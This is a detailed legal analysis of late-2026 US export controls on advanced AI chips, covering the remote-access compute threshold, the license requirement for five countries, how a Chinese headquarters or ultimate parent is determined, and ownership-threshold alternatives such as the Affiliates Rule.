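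BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, which is more generous than its policy on Chinese-owned buyers. If ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary applied to own a cluster of B200s in Norway, BIS would presume denial under the January 2026 policy. It would instead review the application case by case if Nscale applied to own the same cluster and rent it to the subsidiary. ByteDance could get the same computing power either way, but under the lease Nscale would keep control of the hardware and could cut off the service.

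Section 744.24 also does not restrict the customer from copying the results of a training run, including the finished model, to China. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models, but BIS never enforced it, and the November rule removes it.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

The H100's TPP is 15,832, so 757 H100s total 11,984,824 and one more exceeds the threshold. As a check on this conversion, Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP, a national quota under the AI Diffusion Rule, with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each.

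It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A B200 in an ordinary eight-chip server performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers without the sparsity shortcut, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. The version in Nvidia's 72-chip racks has a TPP of 40,000.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Fewest chips above the threshold | Whole servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
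| B200 in an eight-chip server | 36,000 | 334 | 42 eight-chip servers |
| B200 in a 72-chip rack | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks |
| B300 in a 72-chip rack | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks |

The B300's score is so high because it is especially fast on 4-bit numbers, and the formula uses a chip's best result. One B300 therefore counts as almost four H100s toward the threshold, although it is only about two and a half times as fast as one H100 on 8-bit numbers.

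The cluster that ByteDance reportedly planned in Malaysia would contain 36,000 B200s in 72-chip racks. Its TPP would be 36,000 × 40,000 = 1,440,000,000, or 120 times the threshold. Five of its 500 racks would be enough to trigger the control. The much smaller Norwegian cluster, with 2,304 B200s, has a TPP more than seven times the threshold.

BIS set a similar threshold earlier in the AI Diffusion Rule, which included an exception for small orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. A government notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75*, described such quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". The new threshold is less than half the old limit. The stricter limit makes some sense, because it applies specifically to customers from D:5 countries and Macau, whereas the old exception excluded buyers in those places.

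A cluster below the threshold is still useful. DeepSeek released V3, one of the best open models of its time, in December 2024. It reported that the model's final training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed. A cluster of 757 H100s could do that much work in about five months. A developer trying to match the best models of late 2026 would need far more computing power for the final training run, as well as chips for the many experiments that come before it.

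### Cases near the line

If a Japanese cloud company rents 41 eight-chip B200 servers in Osaka to Alibaba, the servers' combined TPP is 11,808,000, so § 744.24 does not require a license. Ordering a 42nd server for Alibaba would raise the total to 12,096,000, and the supplier would need a license to ship it.

TPP measures speed, and the threshold doesn't seem to depend on how long the customer uses the chips. Alibaba could run those 41 servers all year and get almost 2.9 million chip-hours without a license. If it rented 1,000 B200s for one day, it would get only 24,000 chip-hours but would be far over the limit. A limit on speed is easier to check than one on total work, since an inspector can count servers, but it burdens short bursts of use more than steady training.

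The cloud company might also have two Chinese customers, each renting 200 B200s. Each customer would account for 7,200,000 TPP, for a total of 14,400,000. BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent and in another to "companies", which leaves unclear whether customers are counted separately or together. But the threshold is for "aggregate" TPP, and 박's account adds up everything supplied to such companies, so a cautious operator would count the two customers together.

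Alibaba could instead rent 41 servers from each of ten unrelated cloud companies. It would then have 3,280 B200s, almost ten times the limit, without any supplier exceeding it. Alibaba would struggle to train one large model this way, because training needs fast connections between chips, but it could use the chips to answer users' questions or run thousands of separate experiments. BIS would find it hard to spot the pattern without comparing customer lists from several countries.

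#### Two linked sites

Suppose one cloud company has 200 B200s for Tencent in Osaka and another 200 in Sydney. Neither site is over the limit on its own, but the two are counted together if they are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the company's software moves Tencent's jobs to whichever site has free chips, the sites count together and exceed the limit. If Tencent has a separate contract and a separate system at each site, they probably don't count together.

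Many arrangements fall between those two cases. Almost every cloud company connects its data centers somehow, if only to make backups. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That could help a company show how much each group uses. It could also let a company stay below the threshold at each site while selling much more in total, which BIS presumably didn't intend. The customer might also connect the sites itself, without telling the cloud company. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, and commenters could usefully ask whether that would make the sites "linked".

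#### A social media company that trains models

The control exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. BIS says these functions don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption applies only to this use of the chips, so running a social network doesn't exempt all of a company's computing. The exemption also has conditions, according to 박.

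If ByteDance rented 1,000 B200s in Norway, it might use 800 to recommend TikTok videos and 200 to train a language model. If the recommender chips don't count, the other 200 have a TPP of 7,200,000 and the cloud company is below the threshold. But if ByteDance moved 400 of the 800 chips to training for a few hours at night, when TikTok has fewer users, 600 chips would be training the model, with a TPP of 21,600,000. The cloud company would then need a license for the change in use.

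The cloud company would have difficulty noticing this. It can see how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them, but the customer's code may be private, and both jobs run on the same hardware. Some monitoring is possible, since Nscale's lender already requires Nscale to monitor ByteDance's use for suspicious configurations. The categories also overlap. A language model that processes videos to recommend them is arguably part of a recommender system, and ByteDance could use the same model in a chatbot.

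### The five countries

Under the second requirement, sellers have needed a license since November 19 to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. This applies regardless of the number of chips or who the data center's customers are. BIS added the requirement to § 742.6, so sellers are strictly liable for violations. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

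BIS chose the five because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there might be smuggled to China. Chinese companies also rent or build data centers in these places, but they do the same in Norway, Iceland, Japan and Australia, which BIS left out. The list therefore fits BIS's stated concern about smuggling better than a general concern about remote access, which § 744.24 deals with everywhere.

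Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent don't need a license if the seller files reports, which are monthly according to Stan. Microsoft, for example, could fill a data center in Johor without waiting for a license, while a Malaysian competitor there would have to apply for each order. The exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, and the reports give BIS regular information about where their chips are.

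The exemption doesn't extend to § 744.24. If a supplier knows that more chips will go into the cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, it needs a license because of ByteDance, even if it files reports.

The table shows how both requirements apply to chip shipments if the seller knows who the customers are and none of the chips run recommender systems.

| Data center receiving the chips | Customer | License under § 744.24? | License because of the country? |
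|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Local companies | No | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | ByteDance, 1,000 B200s | Yes | Yes |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | American companies | No | No, if the seller reports |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | ByteDance, 1,000 B200s | Yes | No, if the seller reports |
| British-owned, in Norway | ByteDance, 1,000 B200s | Yes | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | Tencent, 300 B200s | No | No |

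BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia told its data centers to follow the rule.

### What happens to existing services?

A data center that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. (Johnson applies the 90 days to pending chip sales, but the only allowance for those is a separate 30-day one for certain shipments already on their way.) BIS wrote that such a data center "must obtain" a license, so an application is not enough. The EAR give the government up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, so an operator that applied on the first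 day could still be waiting when the period ends.

The operator could also reduce the service. Nscale, for example, could keep 41 eight-chip servers in Norway for ByteDance and rent the other 1,976 B200s to customers from elsewhere. That would put Nscale just below the threshold, provided its other sites weren't linked.

BIS is vague about what happens if a company ignores the deadline. It says that data centers without a license will "face future export restrictions", but doesn't describe continued service as a violation in that passage. The likely reason is that export controls apply only to exports, reexports and transfers, and a company that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips isn't clearly doing any of these. BIS can still put pressure on the company by refusing to let it buy more chips, which may be as serious as a fine for a cloud company that has to replace its hardware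 every few years.

It is also unclear what a data center should do if it serves both a Chinese company's recommender systems and that company's model training. Morrison Foerster says the interaction between the 90-day provision and the recommender exemption is an issue.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The rule covers future shipments, but according to Morrison Foerster it also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that Chinese companies were already using remotely. A lot of money depends on whether those assertions are right, because if a supplier should have had a license for the original shipment, BIS could penalize it years later, and General Prohibition Ten could restrict the use of the chips.

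BIS's own statements support the case against it. In 2009 and 2014 it advised that cloud computing was not subject to the EAR. It also calls § 744.24 a "new control" and "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not already cover these rentals.

BIS's best reply is that its old advice was about the service, while the EAR always applied to the chips. In its 2025 statement, BIS warned that a shipment to a cloud company could need a license because of the models the company's customers would train. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement also stayed in the regulations until November 2026. But the 2025 warning applied only when there was knowledge of a weapons or military intelligence purpose, and BIS says it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Neither would justify retroactively treating ordinary commercial rentals as illegal.

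Some deals could still have broken the law. A cloud company might have had a hidden Chinese parent when it bought its chips, or handed the servers over to its customer's staff. Some data centers were in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where chip shipments needed a license anyway. BIS would have to prove such facts case by case, and a rental contract with a Chinese company would not be enough.

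## Which companies count as headquartered in China?

A buyer counts as Chinese under the chip rules if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. The same test applies to Macau and the other embargoed countries. The answer is clear for the overseas subsidiaries of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, whose parents run their businesses from Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen. It is less clear for joint ventures, companies that have moved and companies with new owners, because BIS didn't define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company" when it wrote the test in 2023 or in its May 2026 guidance.

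### Two questions about each buyer

A subsidiary can have a different headquarters from its parent. In December 2024, BIS created a license exception for some high-bandwidth memory. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the shipper must be headquartered in the United States or a close partner country, and its ultimate parent must not be headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The condition about the parent would be redundant if every subsidiary shared its parent's headquarters.

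The test based on the buyer's own headquarters can also cover companies that aren't Chinese-owned. Suppose an American carmaker's subsidiary has its head office in Shanghai and orders an H100 server for its branch in Japan. The ultimate parent is in Detroit, but the buyer's own headquarters is in China, so on a literal reading the seller needs a license.

BIS may not always read "headquartered" so literally. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) gives the example of a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S." or a partner country. Foreign chipmakers usually run their Chinese factories through local subsidiaries, so BIS may have treated the parent's headquarters as the subsidiary's. If it did the same for the carmaker, the sale wouldn't need a license.

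A company's ultimate parent is the company at the top of its ownership chain. If a London group owns a Japanese company through a holding company in Hong Kong, the Japanese company's ultimate parent is in London. The holding company's location would matter only if the holding company bought the chips itself.

### Where is a company's headquarters?

The EAR used "headquartered in" before 2023, for example in a license exception for encryption products, but didn't define it, according to Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*. In its April 2024 corrections, BIS added "wherever located" to one use of the test. This confirms that a Chinese company with a foreign address can still meet the test, but it doesn't explain how to determine where a company is headquartered.

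A company could be registered in the Cayman Islands, with its chief executive and finance team in Beijing, most of its staff and customers in Indonesia, and a founder in Singapore who holds most of the votes. It would be assigned to a different country depending on whether the test is where it is registered, where its management works, where most of its staff and customers are, or where its controlling shareholder lives.

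| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Place of registration | Cayman Islands | A company can choose it for tax or legal reasons |
| Main operations | Indonesia | Staff, sales and assets may point to different countries |
| Location of management | China | Executives can travel or work from several offices |
| Control of votes or the board | Singapore | It shows who has power over the company, not where its headquarters is |

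A company's place of registration is the least plausible measure of where it is headquartered. Alibaba Group and Tencent are both registered in the Cayman Islands, so using this measure would exempt two of the largest Chinese cloud companies from a rule that BIS wrote with such companies in mind.

The location of a company's management is the best test of where it is headquartered. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that a company's "principal place of business", for the purpose of federal lawsuits, is where its officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. The Court said this would normally be the headquarters, provided that decisions were really made there and it wasn't just an office where the board met. A lower court had looked at where Hertz, a car rental company, did the most business, which pointed to California. The case wasn't about export controls,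 but a court interpreting the chip rules could well use the same reasoning.

Control of votes can show whether a company has a parent, which is the other half of the test. One possible model is the EAR's rules on foreign boycotts, which treat a foreign affiliate as "controlled in fact" if an American company can set its general policies or run its daily operations. The rules presume control if, for example, the American company can appoint most of the board or the chief operating officer. BIS hasn't said that this definition applies to chips.

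In the example, most of the votes belong to an individual, who is not a "parent company" and has no headquarters. The test therefore depends on where the company itself is headquartered, which is Beijing if its executives make the decisions there. If the founder lived in Shanghai and the executives worked in Singapore, the company might not count as headquartered in China, even though it is Chinese-owned.

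### Can a company have two ultimate parents?

Lawyers have asked since the test took effect in November 2023 whether an entity can have more than one ultimate parent company, and BIS didn't answer in its May 2026 guidance, according to Baker McKenzie. The regulation refers to an entity "whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" one of the listed places, which suggests a single parent. But one sentence of the guidance refers to entities that "have ultimate parent companies" there. Baker McKenzie thinks the plural arguably prolongs the debate.

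The plural in "entities that have ultimate parent companies" is weak evidence that an entity can have more than one ultimate parent, because BIS was writing about several entities and the plural would be normal English even if each had only one.

The purpose of the rule is a better argument for treating both owners of an equal joint venture as its ultimate parents. If a company could have only one ultimate parent, and an equal partner didn't qualify, ByteDance could set up a joint venture with a Japanese company, take half the shares and have the venture buy chips without a license. The word "ultimate" doesn't rule out two parents either, because two separate chains of ownership can end in the same company. US merger rules, which require companies to notify the government of large deals, treat both owners of an equal joint venture as its ultimate parents.

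The arguments for reading the rule as referring to a single parent are that BIS used the singular, when it could have written "any ultimate parent", and that a seller needs to know what the rule requires before it ships.

The table shows how both readings apply to a 50-50 joint venture in Osaka between a Chinese company and a Japanese company, assuming the venture won't rent computing power to Chinese customers.

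| Arrangement | If only one ultimate parent is possible | If two are possible |
|---|---|---|
| Each partner appoints half the board, and neither can outvote the other | Probably no license, because neither partner controls the venture | License |
| The Chinese partner appoints the chair, who has the deciding vote | License | License |
| The Japanese partner appoints most of the board | Probably no license | Unclear, because BIS hasn't said whether half the shares make a company a parent |
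| The venture's own executives run it from Shanghai | License | License |

The partners' contract can therefore matter as much as their shares. It may let one partner appoint the chief executive, approve the budget or break a tied vote. If both partners must agree on everything, whether the company counts as headquartered in China depends on the question that BIS left open.

If an equal joint venture in Malaysia between an American and a Chinese company had two ultimate parents, the American parent might qualify it for the November 2026 rule's exemption for US-owned buyers while the Chinese parent triggered the headquarters test. The sale would still need a license, because the exemption covers only the license requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries.

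### A Cayman Islands company run from Beijing

If the chief executive and other senior managers of a Cayman holding company make its main decisions in Beijing, the company is almost certainly headquartered there. Its subsidiaries in Singapore or Norway then have a Chinese ultimate parent, even if every company between them and the holding company is registered outside China.

The holding company may belong to another company. Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex, for example, belongs to a Cayman holding company, which ultimately belongs to Alibaba Group. A seller that traced ownership only as far as the Cayman company would fail to identify Alibaba Group as the ultimate parent.

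The location of the headquarters would be less certain if the company's top executives were spread between Beijing, Singapore and California. The seller would have to find out where those executives decide the budget, strategy and senior appointments. The address on the company's website would be some evidence of this but wouldn't prove it.

### A company that moves its head office to Singapore

Moving a subsidiary's head office doesn't change whether it counts as headquartered in China if its ultimate parent stays there, but moving the parent's head office can.

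Suppose a Beijing AI developer with no parent company moves its chief executive, finance chief and legal team to Singapore, and its board starts making its decisions there. Its headquarters is then in Singapore, in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the founders are Chinese citizens and most of the engineers stay in Beijing. If the company only rents an office in Singapore and flies directors in for board meetings, its headquarters is probably still in Beijing.

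Many cases could fall between those examples. The chief executive might spend half the year in each city, or the research team in Beijing might make most of the important decisions. BIS hasn't said which facts would count most, or how long a company must have been in its new location.

Moving to Singapore would no longer let the developer receive chips there without a license, because most shipments to Singapore have needed one since November 2026. But it could still buy them for a data center in Japan. The developer would also no longer count as a Chinese customer under § 744.24, the new control on remote access. A Norwegian cloud company could therefore rent it thousands of B200s, and the rental would not require the cloud company's suppliers to get a license. Being able to rent chips this way might be worth more to the developer than being able to buy its own.

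### A cloud company with a Chinese investor and a Chinese customer

A Korean cloud company doesn't become Chinese just because it has a Chinese minority investor and rents all its chips to one Chinese customer. Holding a minority stake in a company or providing all its revenue doesn't by itself make the investor or customer its parent.

An investor with a minority of the shares may still be the ultimate parent if it can appoint most of the directors, choose the chief executive, or run the company's daily operations under a contract. A right to block a merger or the issue of new shares is weaker evidence of control, because many minority investors have such rights to protect their money.

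If a cloud company's investor is also its customer, the seller should look at the whole relationship. The customer might also lend the money for the chips, approve each purchase and have an option to buy the cloud company. BIS hasn't explained when such influence makes the customer a parent company, which also makes Megaspeed hard to classify.

The license requirement could apply even if the Korean company is independent. Hogan Lovells describes it as covering chips destined "to or for" a company that meets the headquarters test, and a prosecutor might argue that a cluster built for a single Chinese customer is "for" that customer. But that reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's long-held position on cloud computing.

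Since November 2026, a supplier that knows a cloud company's Chinese customer will exceed the threshold in § 744.24 has needed a license, regardless of who owns the cloud company. Ownership therefore matters less for large rentals, but it still determines whether the supplier needs a license when rentals are smaller.

### A company sold to its own managers

If a Chinese group sells its Singapore subsidiary to the subsidiary's managers, the subsidiary may no longer have a Chinese parent. The chip seller needs to know who can now vote the shares, appoint the board and dismiss the chief executive.

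If the managers own the shares personally, the company may have no parent, in which case only its own headquarters matters. That headquarters is in Singapore if the managers really run the business from there. If they run it from Shenzhen, the company still counts as headquartered in China. If they bought it through a holding company headquartered in Hong Kong, that holding company is the ultimate parent, and Hong Kong counts as China. The managers' nationality doesn't matter in any of these cases.

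The former owner may also have lent the managers the money to buy the shares. A normal loan doesn't make the lender a parent company. But if the former owner can also buy the company back cheaply, veto its budget or tell the managers how to vote, BIS could argue that the former owner never gave up control. If the managers secretly hold the shares on the former owner's behalf, the sale isn't genuine.

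A genuine sale of the company helps only with later shipments. If a supplier delivered chips without a required license while the company still had its Chinese parent, the sale would not make that delivery legal.

The reverse deal leaves another gap. Suppose a Chinese group buys a Japanese cloud company that already owns 5,000 B200s. The chips stay in the same building and belong to the same legal entity, so it is unclear whether the "end user" has changed. If it has, the takeover is an in-country transfer that needs a license. If it hasn't, the headquarters test wouldn't require a license for the group to gain control of the chips. The group would still have to consider § 744.24 if it wanted to use a large number of them itself.

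### A fund with Chinese investors

Outside investors often supply most of a private investment fund's money but usually can't run the fund. A manager controls it, deciding what to buy and how to vote the shares it holds.

Suppose Chinese investors provided most of the money for a fund that owns a Japanese cloud company, but an independent company in Singapore manages the fund. If the parent is whoever has the power to make decisions, it is the manager in Singapore, and selling chips to the cloud company doesn't require a license. If the source of the money matters more, the parent is in China. Control seems the better test, because investors who can't direct a company aren't its parent in any ordinary sense.

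US rules for national security reviews of foreign investment similarly define a fund's principal place of business as the place where its general partner, or someone acting for the general partner, primarily directs the fund's activities. This definition doesn't apply to chip sales, but it shows how an American regulator has decided where a business is based.

The answer could change if one Chinese investor owned the manager, could replace it at will or had to approve each investment. Several small Chinese investors would be unlikely to make the fund Chinese unless they acted together. The answer is less clear if the investors were all Chinese state-owned companies. They have a common owner, but a government isn't a "company", and BIS hasn't said whether a government can be an ultimate parent.

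### The duty to check ownership and control

In the summary of its November 2026 rule, BIS wrote that data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. Law firms had already recommended similar checks after the May guidance. Greenberg Traurig advised exporters to identify a customer's parent and headquarters before shipping, and Crowell & Moring recommended tracing the customer's "ultimate beneficial ownership", meaning the people who ultimately own it.

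The duty is broader than the headquarters test. A "person" under the EAR can be an individual or a government as well as a company, and "any" ownership includes a small stake. But finding a Chinese shareholder doesn't by itself mean that a sale needs a license, which still depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

Suppose a startup wants to rent 400 B200s, in eight-chip servers, from a cloud company in Tokyo. The startup has an office in Singapore, and its majority owner is an individual in Shanghai. The owner isn't a parent company, so the startup may not count as Chinese. But once the cloud company knows about the owner, it has reason to ask who makes the startup's decisions. If the owner runs the startup from Shanghai, its headquarters is arguably in China. If so, the rental would need a license, because 400 B200s exceed the threshold in § 744.24.

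Similarly, if a cloud company finds that a Chinese company owns half of a customer, it can't safely accept a one-line statement that the customer is Japanese.

If the duty is read literally, sellers could not carry it out for some customers. A large listed company may have thousands of shareholders, including people in China who own a few shares through a broker. BIS presumably wants sellers to look for stakes that could give someone influence, but the summary doesn't set a minimum size.

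BIS connected the duty to the new remote access control, so it is less clear whether the duty also applies to a sale without remote access. In practice, an exporter needs most of the same information to apply the headquarters test.

### What can an exporter find out?

Public registers are a good start, but they differ in how much they disclose. Singapore's company register lists directors and shareholders, but its separate register of people who control companies isn't public. The Cayman Islands doesn't publish shareholders' names. If a Singapore company is owned by a Cayman holding company, the exporter may therefore have to ask the customer who owns the holding company.

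JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025) describes the same problem under the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on listed companies to businesses they own. It argues that exporters can't comply without getting ownership information from foreign customers. BIS has suspended that rule until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026), but exporters need much the same information to apply the headquarters test.

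| Question | Useful records | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the customer? | Share registers, ownership charts, stock exchange filings | People who hold shares for somebody else |
| Who controls it? | Shareholder agreements, board appointment rights, loan contracts | Unwritten agreements |
| Where is its headquarters? | Annual reports, executives' work locations, board minutes | Decisions made informally somewhere else |
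| Who will use the chips? | Cloud contracts, customer lists, site visits | Resellers and later customers |

An exporter can fill some of the gaps with a certification in which the customer names its ultimate parent, states where its executives work, discloses any Chinese owners and promises to report changes. Investigators can check the certification later, and a false statement may expose the customer to penalties. But a company that is hiding its parent can sign a false certification, so the exporter should compare the answers with other records.

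The exporter may also have to rely on its customer's own screening. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) lists this screening among the conditions of the January 2026 policy on chip sales to China. Each additional party involved could leave out a name.

Accurate ownership information doesn't always show who will receive a company's chips. The House Select Committee on China names Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as the front company through which TSMC chips reached Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. If the committee is right, TSMC could have correctly identified Sophgo's shareholders and still not known where the chips would go.

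If the facts are clear but the law isn't, as with an equal joint venture, the exporter can consult BIS's FAQs on the November 2026 rule, request an advisory opinion on the deal, or apply for a license and wait for the decision before shipping.

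## Would an ownership threshold work better than a headquarters test?

An ownership threshold would settle some cases that the headquarters test leaves open, such as equal joint ventures. But it couldn't replace the headquarters test, because some of the biggest Chinese technology companies have many foreign shareholders. ByteDance, for example, has said that global investors own about 60 percent of it. If a rule counted only shares held by Chinese people and companies, ByteDance might not qualify as Chinese.

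A workable threshold would therefore start with companies headquartered in China and count their ownership stakes in companies abroad. It would replace only the part of the headquarters test about a buyer's "ultimate parent company". BIS would still have to decide where the company at the top of the ownership chain is headquartered.

A wholly owned subsidiary of ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent would need a license under either test. The choice matters more for joint ventures, startups and cloud companies with Chinese investors.

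### The Affiliates Rule

BIS has already written an ownership threshold, the Affiliates Rule, but it covers only companies owned by those on certain US lists, mainly BIS's own Entity List. The rule responded to a gap that SenseTime reportedly used. A listing covered a company's branches in the same country, but not its separately registered subsidiaries. A listing in China also generally didn't cover the same company's sales office in Malaysia, according to BIS's explanation in the Federal Register (2025). BIS could add subsidiaries to the list one by one, but the parent could keep registering new ones.

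The BIS Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extends a listing to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. BIS adds their stakes together, so if one listed company owns 35 percent of a firm and another owns 15 percent, the firm is covered. The strictest restrictions on any listed owner apply to the firm, even if that owner holds the smaller stake.

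The rule was in force for only six weeks. The Trump administration agreed to suspend it as part of a trade deal with China announced on November 1, 2025, according to International Trade Insights (2025). BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule from November 10 and scheduled its automatic return a year later. The day before the rule was due back, BIS extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. BIS had still not considered the public comments on the rule, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). During the suspension, the old standard applies, so separately registered subsidiaries are again not covered by their parents' listings, as Arnold & Porter (2025) explain.

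Even if the Affiliates Rule returns, it won't cover every Chinese company's subsidiaries. If a Shanghai group isn't on a US restricted-party list and has no owners that are, the rule doesn't cover its Malaysian subsidiary, even if the group owns all of the subsidiary. The headquarters test covers that subsidiary, but only for advanced chips and related goods. The Affiliates Rule covers fewer companies but often many more products, because an Entity List entry can apply to everything subject to the EAR.

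Suppose an Inspur company on the Entity List owns a subsidiary in Malaysia. The headquarters test already requires a license to send the subsidiary an H100. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a seller can generally send it ordinary office computers without a license, but those could need one too if the rule returned. The rule would not affect Aivres, Inspur's subsidiary in California, because the rule applies only to foreign companies.

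### Which lists name ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent?

The parent companies of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent don't appear to be on the Entity List or on BIS's Military End-User List, which the Affiliates Rule also uses. BIS put Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex on the Entity List in November 2026, but not Alibaba Group. If the Affiliates Rule returned, Apex's listing would also cover any foreign company that Apex owned at least half of. It would not cover Alibaba Group or Alibaba's other subsidiaries, though BIS advises sellers to be cautious when dealing with the parent of a listed company.

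Alibaba and Tencent are on a different list, the Pentagon's "Chinese Military Companies" operating in the United States. It is known as the 1260H list, after the section of the law that created it. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025 and Alibaba on June 8, 2026. It did not add ByteDance either time. Fortune (2026) reports that Tencent has been seeking removal from the list, and The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* notes that Tencent called its listing "a mistake". The Pentagon doesn't have to publish its evidence.

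| List | Which of the three groups it names | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1260H list | Alibaba and Tencent | The Pentagon can't sign certain contracts with them |
| Entity List | Alibaba's unit Apex, but apparently none of the parents | Sellers need a license to supply the listed company |
| Military End-User List | Apparently none | Sellers need a license for specified goods |

The 1260H list began as a way to "name and shame" companies, but Congress has since attached penalties to it, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From June 30, 2027, it also can't sign contracts that include their goods or services, with an exception for components. Neither ban stops Nvidia from selling chips to Tencent, and a 1260H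 listing doesn't trigger the Affiliates Rule.

### Thresholds of 50 and 25 percent

BIS copied its threshold from the Treasury Department, which uses it for financial sanctions. When Treasury puts a person or company on its main sanctions list, Americans generally can't do business with that party and must freeze any of its property they hold. The same restrictions apply automatically to any company that is at least 50 percent owned by sanctioned parties, counted together, and sellers can be liable even if they didn't know about the ownership, according to JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule*.

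If a sanctioned company owns 50 percent of a second company, which owns 50 percent of a third, Treasury treats the third as sanctioned too. It considers the second company fully sanctioned, so it counts that company's whole 50 percent stake in the third rather than the 25 percent that multiplying the two stakes would give. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) compares this to a light switch that is either on or off at each step, and reports that BIS has adopted the principle.

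The Commerce Department uses a lower threshold in its 2023 rule for companies that receive federal subsidies to build chip factories. The rule limits their dealings with "foreign entities of concern". A company outside China can count as one if the Chinese government, or people and companies based in China, hold at least 25 percent of its shares, votes or board seats. The rule doesn't apply to sales of AI chips abroad.

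### Tests that measure control

When the US government reviews foreign investments, it considers who controls a company and sets no minimum ownership percentage. The rules define control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the owner uses it. That power can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, special shares, contracts or an informal agreement to act together. Ordinary protections for minority investors, such as a right to block the sale of the whole company, don't count as control on their own.

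The ban on Pentagon contracts uses the same definition. If Alibaba owned 30 percent of a cloud company and could choose its management, the Pentagon couldn't sign a covered contract with that company, even though a 50 percent ownership rule would not apply to it.

### An example with two Chinese shareholders

Suppose a data center company in Osaka wants to buy servers with H100s for Japanese customers. A holding company in Singapore owns 60 percent of it, and a Japanese bank owns the other 40 percent. The table shows who owns the holding company. The founder's special shares carry ten votes each.

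| Shareholder in the holding company | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A company headquartered in Beijing | 30% | 5.9% |
| A company headquartered in Shenzhen | 25% | 5.0% |
| The founder, a Singaporean | 45% | 89.1% |

The founder runs the holding company from Singapore, and local executives run the data center company from Osaka.

The Chinese shareholders' combined stake in the data center company depends on how it is counted. Multiplying along the chain gives the Beijing company 18 percent (30 percent of 60 percent) and the Shenzhen company 15 percent, for a total of 33 percent. Treasury instead looks at each link in turn. The two companies together own 55 percent of the holding company, so if both were sanctioned, the holding company would be too, and so would the data center company, because the holding company owns 60 percent of it.

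The next table applies each test to the data center company, including tests that don't currently govern chip sales.

| Test | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters test | Probably not | The company is run from Osaka and its parent from Singapore |
| Affiliates Rule, neither Chinese shareholder listed | No | There is no listed owner |
| Affiliates Rule, only the Beijing company listed | No, but the seller should investigate | The listed stake in the holding company is 30% |
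| Affiliates Rule, both listed | Yes | 55% of the holding company, which owns 60% |
| Treasury's 50 percent rule, both sanctioned | Yes | 55% of the holding company, which owns 60% |
| A 50 percent rule counting every company headquartered in China | Yes | 55% of the holding company, which owns 60% |
| 25 percent test | Yes | The combined indirect stake is 33% |
| Control test | Probably not | The founder has 89.1% of the votes in the holding company |

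The founder's extra votes matter for the headquarters and control tests but not for the 50 percent rules. BIS confirms in its FAQ that the Affiliates Rule concerns ownership, not control, according to Thompson Hine (2025).

If the special votes expired, the two Chinese companies could outvote the founder by 55 to 45. Whether they controlled the holding company would then depend on whether they had agreed to act together. If the founder and the other senior managers instead moved to Shanghai and ran the holding company from there, the headquarters test would probably cover the data center company, even though nobody had bought or sold a share.

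### Certainty and ease of checking

Under a threshold of "50 percent or more", an equal joint venture between a Chinese and a Japanese company would count as Chinese, regardless of how their contract divided control.

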